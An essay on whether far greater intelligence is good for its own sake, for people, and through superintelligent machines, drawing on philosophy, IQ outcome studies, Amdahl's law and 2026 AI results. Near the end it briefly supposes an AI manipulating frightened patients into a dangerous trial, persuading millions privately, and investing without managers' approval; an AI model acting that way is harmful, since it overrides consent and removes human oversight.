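In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to praising machines for unfeeling intelligence. At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, how a system with no empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. He replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

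Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks". OpenAI's charter similarly defines artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work. Vallor thinks these definitions reduce human intelligence to performing tasks and leave out anything without a price or a correct solution, such as playing with your child, where it is a mistake to look for the most efficient way to finish. She points out that nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us. In her view, Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as we do, only more intensely.

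Bengio's question didn't answer hers, because a brain could be a machine and still do much that matters besides completing tasks. But he was warning about AI's dangers, so he had good reason to define it by what it can do. A machine that can outwit people may be dangerous whether or not it feels anything. A definition based on tasks is misleading only when people treat a high score on those tasks as a measure of worth.

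Vallor considers experience part of thinking. She told Nautilus, in *AI Is the Black Mirror*, that thinking without experience is "like water without the hydrogen". If we define intelligence that way, it is much easier to see why it might be good for its own sake, but some or all of that value may belong to the experience. Her objection has less force against Kurzweil's merged humans than against machines, since merged humans would presumably still love and grieve. Vallor is certain that today's AI systems feel nothing. If she is right, they lack what most of these philosophers thought gave the intellect its worth.

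### A superintelligence that counts grass

The lonely machine could instead have feelings. The American philosopher John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. A superintelligence could have the same taste. It would exist alone with an endless lawn, count the blades by methods no human could follow, and enjoy every minute.

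This universe seems better than the one with the unfeeling machine, but how much of the improvement is due to intelligence? The main theories of well-being, which try to explain what makes a life go well for whoever lives it, give different answers:

- **Hedonism.** A life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. The grass-counter has a very good life, but a simple creature that felt the same pleasure would have an equally good one. Mill could disagree only if counting grass by advanced methods is a higher pleasure.
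- **Desire theories.** A life goes well when people get what they want. The grass-counter gets everything it wants. Intelligence helps people satisfy their desires, but it is good for its own sake only for those who want it for its own sake. Rawls's conclusion was similar. If counting grass really is at the centre of the man's most rational plan of life, then it is good for him.
- **Objective list theories.** Some things are good for us whether or not we want them. A typical list includes pleasure, knowledge, achievement and friendship. The grass-counter has plenty of pleasure and a great deal of trivial knowledge, but no friends. These lists usually include knowledge, not the intelligence needed to acquire it.
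- **Perfectionism.** A life goes well when it develops and uses the capacities central to one's nature. On Hurka's version, the number of blades is a poor thing to know because it explains nothing else. The ingenious methods of counting would be worth more than the count.

Only perfectionism comes close to valuing intelligence for its own sake, and even perfectionism requires us to use our intelligence. On the other theories, the superintelligence could lose most of its intelligence and be no worse off, as long as it still enjoyed its counting and didn't mind the loss.

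Korsgaard would say that whether something is good for a creature depends on the creature's nature. Friendship is good for people because it suits their nature, but it would do little for a tortoise, which is usually solitary. Perhaps understanding is good for us in the same way, because we are curious animals. That would explain why it matters to people and not to sponges. But it would also limit how much understanding we should want, just as a rabbit needs only a limited number of carrots.

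### How much would a millionfold increase add?

Even if intelligence has some value for its own sake, at least in a mind that feels and has decent aims, Kurzweil's conclusion that vastly more of it would be vastly better depends on how quickly that value grows. Quality of thought has no obvious unit, but for illustration we can assume it has one and count the value added by the first doubling of human intelligence as 1.

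| How value grows with intelligence | Value added by a millionfold increase |
|---|---|
| In proportion | 999,999 |
| With the square root | about 2,400 |
| By the same amount with each doubling | about 20 |
| By half as much with each doubling as with the one before | about 2 |
| Not at all beyond twice the human level | 1 |

A millionfold increase in intelligence is about 20 doublings. If each doubling adds the same value, the first ten, which multiply intelligence by about a thousand, would provide half the benefit. Making 20 people twice as intelligent would add about as much value as making one person a million times as intelligent, if we can add up value across people, which Korsgaard denies. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2099 intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as it was when he wrote. A trillion trillionfold increase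 is about 80 doublings, so it would add only about four times as much value as a millionfold increase.

The returns to greater intelligence may diminish. If general principles are worth more than isolated facts, the best discoveries may come fairly early. Learning that all living things on Earth are related improves our understanding of life more than describing another thousand beetles would. Some goods also have an upper limit. For example, a listener who already understands every relation between the notes of a symphony can't discover any more of them.

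But returns could also increase. Ten ideas form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of ideas a mind can consider together more than quadruples the connections it might notice, though most would be uninteresting. The order that Anaxagoras wanted to understand may also be too complicated for any human mind. Most of the value might then come late, when a mind became intelligent enough to understand it.

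Greater speed is a special case. Someone who thought a million times faster could fit a million years of contemplation into one year. If each moment were equally good, the value would grow in proportion to her speed. But the added value would come from having more time to think, and she could get the same benefit by living a million times longer with an ordinary mind.

Such a mind's value for its own sake is also distinct from its moral status, so even the top row of the table would not imply that its interests count a million times as much as ours.

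We can't find out by experiment which row is right, and imagination may not help either. Moore argued in *The Ideal* that we can't compare the value of things unless we have them before our minds. We are therefore not entitled to claim or deny that something we can't imagine would be better than the best things we can. Kurzweil holds that people with today's intelligence can't comprehend life after the Singularity. If he is right, he can hope that it will contain goods far greater than any we know, but he can't yet have good grounds for saying so.

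## Would becoming far more intelligent be good for a person?

Even if greater intelligence has little value for its own sake, it could make a person's life go better. Researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of people of differing intelligence for decades to see how their lives turned out. They measured intelligence with tests of skills such as reasoning, vocabulary and arithmetic, which capture only part of a person's ability to achieve goals.

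### Can someone be too clever?

Some people believe that extra intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120, or even does harm. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested this in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, using four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. The participants took ability tests in youth, and researchers later recorded outcomes such as education, income, weight, depression and social life. Brown and his colleagues then checked whether the relationship between ability and each outcome was better described by a straight line or by a curve, which could level off or turn downwards.

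The straight lines fit the data almost as well as the curves. They accounted on average for between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the variation between people, depending on the outcome, and allowing for curves added only about 0.1 percentage points. Higher ability generally either helped or made practically no difference. Brown and colleagues found no level at which it stopped being useful and no harm from having a lot of it.

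A later study of financial outcomes, *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, did find some curved relationships, mostly at the extremes. People of average ability had the most debt, while those with low or high ability had the least, which doesn't suggest a drawback to high ability. A straight line still fitted best for financial stress.

*Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) found that Norwegian men who scored higher on the army's ability tests at about 18 were less likely to be diagnosed with a mental disorder later. Among the 272,351 men studied, doctors diagnosed a disorder between the ages of 36 and 40 in about 30 percent of those in the lowest of nine ability bands and 10 percent of those in the highest. The risk fell steadily from band to band for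 almost every disorder. The main exception was bipolar disorder, which had little connection to ability. A survey of American members of Mensa, a society for people with very high IQ scores, did find more mental disorders than national averages would predict, but clever people who join such a society may differ from those who don't. The Norwegian study avoided this problem because nearly all men born in Norway in the 1970s had to take the tests.

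### Longer lives, but not happier ones

Children who score higher on intelligence tests tend to live longer. *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality* cites a summary of 16 studies in which each additional 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) was associated with a 24 percent lower risk of dying during the study.

*Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample* (Iveson, Čukić and colleagues, 2017) compared brothers and sisters to check whether clever children live longer only because they come from richer homes. It followed 2,307 Scots from 728 families, who had all taken the same intelligence test at about age 11. An extra standard deviation in test score went with a 24 percent lower risk of death across the whole group and a 21 percent lower risk within families. Nordmo and colleagues also compared brothers, and found that the link between intelligence and mental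 disorders became weaker but did not disappear.

Comparing siblings removes most of the influence of the home, but siblings share only about half of their genes, so genetic differences between them might still affect both intelligence and health. *The association between intelligence and lifespan is mostly genetic*, a study of twins, argues for this explanation. If so, making someone more intelligent with a drug or an implant might not lengthen her life at all.

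Behaviour probably matters too. In a study of 65,765 Scots, 25,143 of whom died, childhood intelligence predicted cancer deaths only for smoking-related cancers. This is easier to explain if intelligence helped people avoid or give up cigarettes than if clever people simply have sturdier bodies.

Childhood hardship can also cancel the benefit. Yu, Haynie and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk*, followed 49,853 American children who had taken tests at age seven. Among those with the least hardship, each additional standard deviation of IQ went with a 23 percent lower risk of dying by their fifties. Among the 8,731 who had grown up poor, typically with separated parents, the risk was 4 percent lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

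The evidence on happiness is much less favourable. According to PsyPost, Veenhoven and Choi reviewed 23 studies in 2012 and found no correlation between people's intelligence and how happy they said they were.

Armitage, Wootton and colleagues (2024) tested whether intelligence affects wellbeing in *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing*. Chance largely determines which of their parents' gene variants children inherit, so researchers can estimate the effect of intelligence by checking whether people with variants linked to higher intelligence have greater wellbeing. They found no overall effect. When they held years of schooling constant, an extra standard deviation of intelligence lowered wellbeing by a tiny amount, about 0.04 standard deviations. The method works only if the variants don't affect wellbeing by some other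 route, and it was less reliable for the second result because the variants were relatively weak predictors.

They also studied young adults in Britain who had taken an intelligence test at age eight. Those with higher scores were slightly more satisfied with their lives but slightly less happy.

So within the human range, intelligence seems to help people get more education, money and years of life without making them much happier. How good that is for them depends partly on which theory of well-being is correct. Someone who values achievement and knowledge will see a large benefit, while a hedonist will see a smaller one, though a longer life that is equally happy from year to year contains more happiness.

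### Getting ahead of other people

Some of these benefits may leave other people worse off. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) quotes the bioethicist Søren Holm, who asked what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everyone could go there. An applicant whose IQ rises by 15 points may win a place at Oxford she would otherwise have missed, but if every applicant's IQ rises by 15 points, the same people get the places as before.

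Studies that compare people within one society can't show how much of intelligence's advantage in income or status would remain if everyone became more intelligent. Health is different because one person's lower risk of a heart attack does not raise her neighbour's. Bostrom and Ord point out that greater intelligence could also help people cure diseases and reduce poverty, which would benefit people who had not become more intelligent.

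Veenhoven and Choi's review suggests that such shared benefits may matter more for happiness than personal ones. People seem to benefit from living in a country with high average intelligence test scores, even though their own scores make no difference. But countries with high scores also tend to be rich and to have good schools, which can raise both scores and happiness. If other people's intelligence is the cause, living among more intelligent people would do more for a person's happiness than an implant that raised only their own intelligence.

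### Beyond the highest scores

Almost everyone in these studies was within three standard deviations of the average. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 66 of the 48,558 people in Brown's samples would have had an IQ above 145, and one or two above 160. The top band in the Norwegian study included everyone above about 126. The results are good evidence against the idea that intelligence becomes harmful at an IQ of 120, but only weak evidence about people at 160 and no evidence about minds beyond the human range.

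Extending the straight lines indefinitely gives implausible results. If each standard deviation reduced the risk of death by 24 percent without limit, someone 20 standard deviations above average would have about one 240th of the usual risk. But intelligence can't prevent some deaths, such as those caused by falling trees. And because IQ is only a ranking, we can't infer from the lines what would happen if the underlying ability doubled, let alone if it doubled 20 times.

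Clever people also live in a world that suits them. A woman with an IQ of 150 can marry someone she finds interesting, read books by people cleverer than she is and work on problems that challenge her. All of this depends on her intelligence being fairly close to other people's. A millionfold increase might leave her with nobody to talk to, and no study of ordinary lives could have detected this problem.

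### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Any argument for a much larger increase therefore cannot rely on data. Bostrom (2008) gives one in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one of three capacities (staying healthy, thinking and feeling) far beyond what any human could reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most people alive today to become posthuman. He accepts that other posthuman lives would be wretched, and he sets aside the cost, the risks and the effects on society.

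Bostrom's main argument about thinking is based on the people who already do it best. A gifted musician usually puts more effort into improving her playing than someone with no ear for music does. Fame and money explain part of this, so Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life, with books, paints and instruments but no audience. He expects that the most gifted would still work at least as hard as the others to develop their abilities. An improvement in ability doesn't seem to lose its appeal as people become more gifted, whereas a hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper. He argues that if each improvement is worth having, up to the level of the most gifted people alive, it would be strange for the next one to be worth nothing.

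This is a reasonable argument for going somewhat beyond the human range, but Bostrom admits that it isn't a proof. He notes that some people may have become excellent musicians because they cared unusually strongly about music from the start. Their appetite for more would then reflect their personality, not the value of the extra ability. Also, the best judges we have are only slightly better placed than the rest of us to assess a mind a million times more powerful than their own.

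Bostrom's other argument is that posthumans could have many thoughts and feelings that we can't, and it would be surprising if our small share of the possibilities included all the best ones. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees vast plains, forests and a sea, and suggests that so much land probably contains something of great value.

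Some of the worst places to live are probably outside the valley too. The sage's argument gives the tribe a reason to send scouts, but not to move everyone overnight to a place nobody has seen.

Bostrom illustrates the idea with someone celebrating her 170th birthday. She listens to music that is as much better than Mozart's as Mozart's is than bad background music, plays a game more enjoyable than anything from her first century, and works hard to help people who have suffered misfortunes. Her life sounds excellent, but she also has perfect health, great warmth and delightful friends, which most of us would want even if we became no more intelligent. Bostrom can fairly include them because he is defending all three kinds of enhancement together.

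### Would she still be the same person?

A posthuman life might be good without being good for the person who gives up a human one to get it. Bostrom asks us to suppose that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. If a scientist gradually replaced Bloggs's memories, skills and personality with Haydn's, there would be another Haydn in the world, but Bloggs would probably have ceased to exist, and so would not have benefited.

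Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman need not be like this, because a person could keep what she had and add to it. He is most confident that she would remain herself if the change met these conditions:

- It adds or improves abilities without sacrificing old ones.
- It happens gradually.
- She freely and competently chooses each step.
- She can still use her old abilities from time to time.
- She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires.
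- She keeps many of her relationships.
- The change fits the story of her life as she understands it.

Kurzweil's plan to add artificial layers to a living brain could meet several of these conditions. But relationships would be hard to keep, especially for someone who thought a million times faster than her husband. The marriage might survive if he changed at the same pace.

Bostrom also compares becoming posthuman with growing up. An adult has far greater mental powers than she had as a baby, remembers nothing of that time and wants quite different things. If such changes end a person's existence, so does growing up, yet nobody thinks growing up is bad for a child. Bostrom adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would consider it a misfortune not to.

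The comparison with a baby growing up is a good answer to the claim that every profound change destroys the person, but it is less reassuring about whether the change is worth making. Babies have no marriages or half-finished novels to lose, and they are surrounded by adults who have already grown up and can tell them that it turns out well. Bostrom partly accepts the point about commitments. In his example, becoming posthuman might be bad overall for Mr Bloggs if he is devoted to his wife and one of her deepest wishes is that he stay human. But Bostrom thinks most people's commitments are not like that, and that they could keep many of their promises better with greater abilities.

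### Agar's defence of human limits

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts modest enhancements but opposes radical ones, which would raise our abilities far beyond what is currently possible for human beings. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some values are relative to a species. An experience or a relationship can be precious to members of one species and worth little to members of another, without either being mistaken. Someone who became radically more intelligent might stop caring about most of what now makes her life worth living. The gains might be valuable to the being she became, but she has little reason to want them now.

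Agar developed the argument in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He contrasts an objective standard, on which a larger improvement is always better for us, with a human-centred one, on which a larger improvement can be worth less than a smaller one. The objective standard works well when we care about results. If an engineer needs to know whether a bridge will hold, the more powerful the calculation the better. But a computer can do the calculation, so she doesn't need to change her brain to benefit from it.

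The human-centred standard applies to activities that we value for their own sake. On Agar's account, we can engage with achievements somewhat beyond our own because we can imagine ourselves performing them. A weekend chess player can replay a grandmaster's game, see with some effort why each move was good, and wish she could play like that. If a machine's move is good for reasons that would take her a thousand years to follow, she can see that it wins but can't imagine finding it. Agar would say that playing like the machine would be less valuable to her than playing like the grandmaster.

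Bostrom had already answered a simpler version of this objection, that becoming a posthuman would make no more sense for a human than becoming a rhododendron would for a clover. He replies that a plant does well by flourishing as the kind of plant it is, while a person's interests depend partly on what she cares about, which may include understanding far more than humans can. If humans do have a natural purpose, the most respectable candidate is Aristotle's, the use of reason, and a posthuman could fulfil that better than we can.

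Agar's argument doesn't depend on a natural purpose, so this reply doesn't fully answer it. He and Bostrom disagree about whose standards should decide whether the change is good. A six-year-old who loves toy trains might be horrified to learn that in ten years he will find them boring and want to kiss people instead, but we don't let his present tastes decide whether he should grow up. Bostrom thinks we may be in the same position, with pleasures ahead of us that we can't yet appreciate. But an addict may also come to prefer a life he would once have dreaded, and we don't take his later preference as proof that the change was good for him. We can tell these two cases apart because we know a lot about adults and addicts, but we have no comparable knowledge of posthumans.

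Agar's view is therefore more convincing as a reason not to give up what we love for something we can't assess than as a claim that the gains would be worth little to us. Wanting to understand things that are beyond us is as human as loving a spouse, and many people already want this.

### The reversal test

People who resist greater intelligence may simply be attached to what they are used to. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price, including the reliable service and the cheaper, less reliable one. About 60 percent of the customers with reliable service and 58 percent of those with unreliable service chose to keep what they had. Only 6 percent of each group chose the other group's service. Bostrom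 and Ord designed the reversal test to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs.

Applied to intelligence, the test works like this:

1. Someone claims that making people more intelligent would be bad overall, even if the method were medically safe.
2. We ask whether making people less intelligent would be good.
3. If she says no, she must believe that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse.
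4. Intelligence could have had many different levels, and few of them are likely to be local optima. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we happened to be at one, so she owes us an explanation.
5. If she can't give a good one, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test also applies to one person's choices. Hardly anyone would want to become a little less intelligent. Someone who would also refuse to become a little more intelligent has to explain why her present level is just right for her.

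Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a human trait as it is. Bostrom and Ord consider making everyone four inches taller. Nobody would gain much, and doorways, cars and clothes would no longer fit.

Evolution may have given our ancestors the best level of intelligence for them, but that level is unlikely to still be the best for us, because food, childbirth and daily life have changed since then. Mark Walker, a philosopher at New Mexico State University, raised a different worry in an io9 interview republished by the think tank IEET. He said that "a sort of equilibrium has been hammered out by evolution" among different kinds of intelligence. Upsetting it might produce people who were brilliant at physics but had no modesty or sympathy. This worry is harder to dismiss, because increasing one ability could make a person worse off even if increasing all of them together would not.

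Walker would rather start by making people happier, since happy people tend to be better friends, workers and students. The genetic study by Armitage and colleagues gives this view some support. Intelligence had no overall effect on wellbeing, but an extra standard deviation of wellbeing raised intelligence by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The difficulty of changing over is another possible explanation. Schools would need new lessons, and parents might struggle with children much cleverer than themselves. Bostrom and Ord answer that we would face these difficulties once but benefit permanently. Uncertainty alone also doesn't justify refusing, because the results could be better than expected as well as worse. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans without being able to foresee poetry or medicine.

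### Poison in the water

It is hard to weigh these costs and risks without letting status quo bias back in, so Bostrom and Ord devised a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and can't be removed. It will cause mild brain damage in everyone, lowering the average IQ from 100 to 95. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 5 points. Most people would agree that everyone should take it to keep the average at 100.

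Many years later, the poison begins to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover and the average will rise to 105. Almost everyone would say that they should not add more poison to the water to stop this. But anyone who says so must think an average of 105 is better than 100, even after counting the new school lessons and the friction in families. If so, it should also be good to take the therapy when there has never been any poison.

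This is a powerful argument for small improvements, because it removes the appeal of leaving things alone. People who do nothing become more intelligent, and they would have to drink poison to keep their present intelligence. Its weak point is risk, because by the time the water clears, people have lived with the therapy for years and know that it is safe. Someone who turns down a new therapy today doesn't have that knowledge, so her caution need not be a bias. Bostrom and Ord assume that the treatment is medically safe, so their argument doesn't apply until we have good evidence that it is.

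### From five points to a millionfold

The reversal test shows that a little more intelligence would probably be better for us and a little less would probably be worse. It doesn't show how long further increases would keep helping. Suppose each of the next five doublings of intelligence would make a person's life better by one unit, and every doubling after that would make it worse by one unit. She would pass the reversal test, since a small increase would be good for her and a small decrease bad. But a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, would add five units and subtract about fifteen, leaving her life about ten units worse.

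Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that their reversal test is less conclusive about very large changes. It would be a coincidence if our current level of intelligence were exactly the best one, but not if the best level were somewhere between ours and a million times more. The losses from the transition would also be larger. New school lessons are a temporary nuisance, but a person who outgrew her marriage, her profession and her language might never replace them.

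Another of their footnotes suggests extending the thought experiment to a long series of poisonings. In each round, people take a therapy to protect their intelligence, and the poison later disappears, leaving them a little cleverer. If intelligence had a unit and each round increased it by 1 percent, about 1,400 rounds would multiply it by a million. Bostrom and Ord ask at which round people should refuse the therapy or keep the poison.

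It is difficult to name a point at which more intelligence would stop being good for a person, but there may still be one. Someone can sweeten bitter tea a grain of sugar at a time, never notice a difference, and still end up with syrup. She can taste the tea as she goes, but we would have to judge the thousandth round of increases now, without having experienced any past the first.

Agar has an unusually good answer to the reversal test. He welcomes modest improvements, so he doesn't claim that our present level of intelligence is ideal. And if he is right that value depends on the kind of being one is, it is no coincidence that the best level for us is fairly close to our own. The best level for a species ten times as intelligent would likewise be close to theirs.

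But this answer creates a difficulty for him. If a modest improvement changes what a person can imagine and enjoy, her best level may rise too, and another modest improvement may then be good for her. She could become far more intelligent through steps that each seemed worthwhile when she took them. Whether the overall change was good for her would depend on which standards we used, the ones she started with or the ones she ended with, and I don't think either set automatically has priority.

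A gradual route has a practical advantage whichever standard is right, because people can stop if it is going badly, provided they have enough time to notice. Childhood gives parents nearly two decades to watch for problems. If Kurzweil's enlargement of the brain began in 2038 and reached a millionfold in 2045, a person's intelligence would have to double about every four months. She would have little time to see how one doubling had affected her friendships before the next.

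## What would far more intelligent machines do for people, and what would they endanger?

People can benefit from intelligence that isn't their own, just as a patient benefits from a surgeon's skill. Machines far more intelligent than we are might cure our diseases and leave our minds, friendships and marriages as they were. How soon they could do this depends on how much of the work is thinking.

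### Two minutes of thinking and six years of waiting

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and scientists spend four of those years thinking and six growing cells, treating animals, recruiting patients and waiting for results. A machine that thought a million times faster would do the thinking in about two minutes, but the rest would still take six years. The project would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

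Extra thinking adds little to a project that is short of data, materials, time or people who consent to take part. An economist would say that the marginal return to intelligence, which is what one more unit of it adds while everything else stays the same, is low in such a project.

If thinking takes up a fraction p of the time in any project and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it.

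| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | A million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| All of it | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the drug project, thinking ten times as fast saves more than three and a half years, while going from ten times to a million times as fast saves less than another five months.

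### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, made the same point without the arithmetic. He used "thinkism" for the belief that progress is slow only because we lack thinking power. He argued that nobody, however clever, could discover how cells age by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

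Kelly argued that a superintelligence could not replace experiments by simulating the cell or the particle. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and scientists have to check against reality whether the missing part mattered. He was objecting to the idea of instant progress, but he did think that simulations would help scientists choose the most promising experiments and that AI would make discovery much faster.

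Kelly also asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels and each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. If each level took ten times as much as the last, a millionfold increase would produce only six more levels, a much more modest gain than Kurzweil forecast.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more optimistic in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which shares its title with the critical book chapter on Kurzweil. He imagined millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He proposed that we ask of any task how much being smarter would help and how soon, and listed five things that could hold such a system back:

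- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb mind could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the need for consent all slow things down, sometimes for good reasons.
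- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei nevertheless predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that these depend mostly on ingenuity. The same few researchers often make several of them, and some come long after they were possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

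The CRISPR example is a good answer to Kelly, because a cleverer reader of the existing literature might have seen the possibility much sooner. But we remember CRISPR because it worked. A biologist in 1990 would have had many other promising ideas, and only experiments could have shown which would fail. Amodei also cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people could. It learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so its success is evidence that data matters as well as intelligence.

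Amodei expects, among other results, cancer deaths to fall by 95 percent or more and the human lifespan to reach about 150 years. He notes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. But as he acknowledges, much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood. That gain can't be repeated, so a second doubling would require slowing ageing.

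### Redesigning the other 60 percent

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the project stays the same, but a better thinker might change the rest too. Amodei expects that other things will hold AI back at first, but that it will gradually find ways around them. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on the forum LessWrong, goes further and asks how anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be avoided.

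A machine that designed better drugs could shorten clinical trials as well as the research that precedes them. Amodei points out that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Suppose half of all patients recover without treatment and a new drug raises this to 55 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 1,560 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If a better drug raised recovery to 90 percent, about 17 in each group would be enough.

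Far more intelligent machines couldn't save all the time spent testing drugs. A trial with 17 treated patients would almost certainly miss a fatal side effect that strikes one person in a thousand. And if a drug is meant to prevent dementia 20 years from now, researchers have to wait or find an earlier sign that reliably predicts dementia. They can check that the sign is reliable only if someone has already followed patients for long enough.

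If the machine cut the six years of other work to three, the project would go more than three times as fast. To make it go a million times as fast, the machine would have to cut those six years to about three minutes. So the reply to Kelly makes large benefits plausible, but it does not support a millionfold speedup.

Consent differs from the other bottlenecks because it exists to protect people. A machine that invented a quicker way to measure ageing would remove an obstacle. If it talked frightened patients into a dangerous trial, the trial would start sooner, but few of us would count that as progress.

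### Being clever and having power

A machine may know exactly what to do and still lack the power to do it. This distinction is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They say that talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" has clouded our reasoning, and that we should separate capability from power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because he can outthink everyone else.

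Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. A company must first turn a model into a useful product. Users then have to learn how to work with it, and organisations or laws may have to change. Any of these steps can take years. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. A more capable model does not remove such obstacles, even if it can improve its own design.

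Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people have fewer natural limits than we suppose, because human ability depends on tools, including AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander objected that our ancestors evolved on the savannah, where nobody needed to forecast as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a modern team with polls, training and simple software can already extract almost all the information in the evidence.

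That is plausible for elections, where much of the uncertainty may be irreducible. It is less reassuring about persuasion, because a machine no more persuasive than a good salesman could still have a hundred million private conversations at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different things, but people may also give machines power because the machines are capable. A firm whose AI system chooses better investments than its managers do has a reason to let the system invest without asking them. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish expects profit and the rivalry between the United States and China to overcome many of the obstacles to using AI.

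### What AI had done for people by late 2026

If the marginal returns to intelligence depend on what else a task needs, AI should have achieved the most in fields that need little besides thinking. The evidence from 2026 fits this quite well.

Mathematical research needs no laboratory, patients or permission, and in 2026 AI helped settle some of the field's most famous open problems. In November, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dated from 1859. The same month, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, an old problem about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, The Quantum Insider reported. However, when OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to the model behind its 722 papers, the model solved or made progress on only 372 of them, or roughly 9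 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. There were more papers than that because some problems had more than one.

Solving a famous problem may also have little practical use. One task in computer science is to check whether any three numbers in a long list add up to zero. Experts had long believed that for a list of n numbers, the number of steps must grow roughly as n². *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved this with a proof from another internal Anthropic model, which lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The result matters because it overturns that belief. For a list of a million numbers, it would reduce the number of steps by about 1 percent, and the new method's extra complications would probably add more work than that saves.

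Medical diagnosis is closer to most people's needs. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system diagnosed 83 percent correctly, and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. If that difference held up in real hospitals, the system would correctly diagnose another 33 of every hundred such patients. But in a simulation, test results arrive at once and nobody is too ill or confused to answer questions. A correct diagnosis also helps a patient little when doctors have no treatment to offer.

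In software, AI has raised activity far more than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Amdahl's law offers a rough explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have been about 36 percent of the work behind a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing on it. On those figures, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56 percent. This is an illustration, since activity is not quite the same as speed, and some of the extra code may have been less useful.

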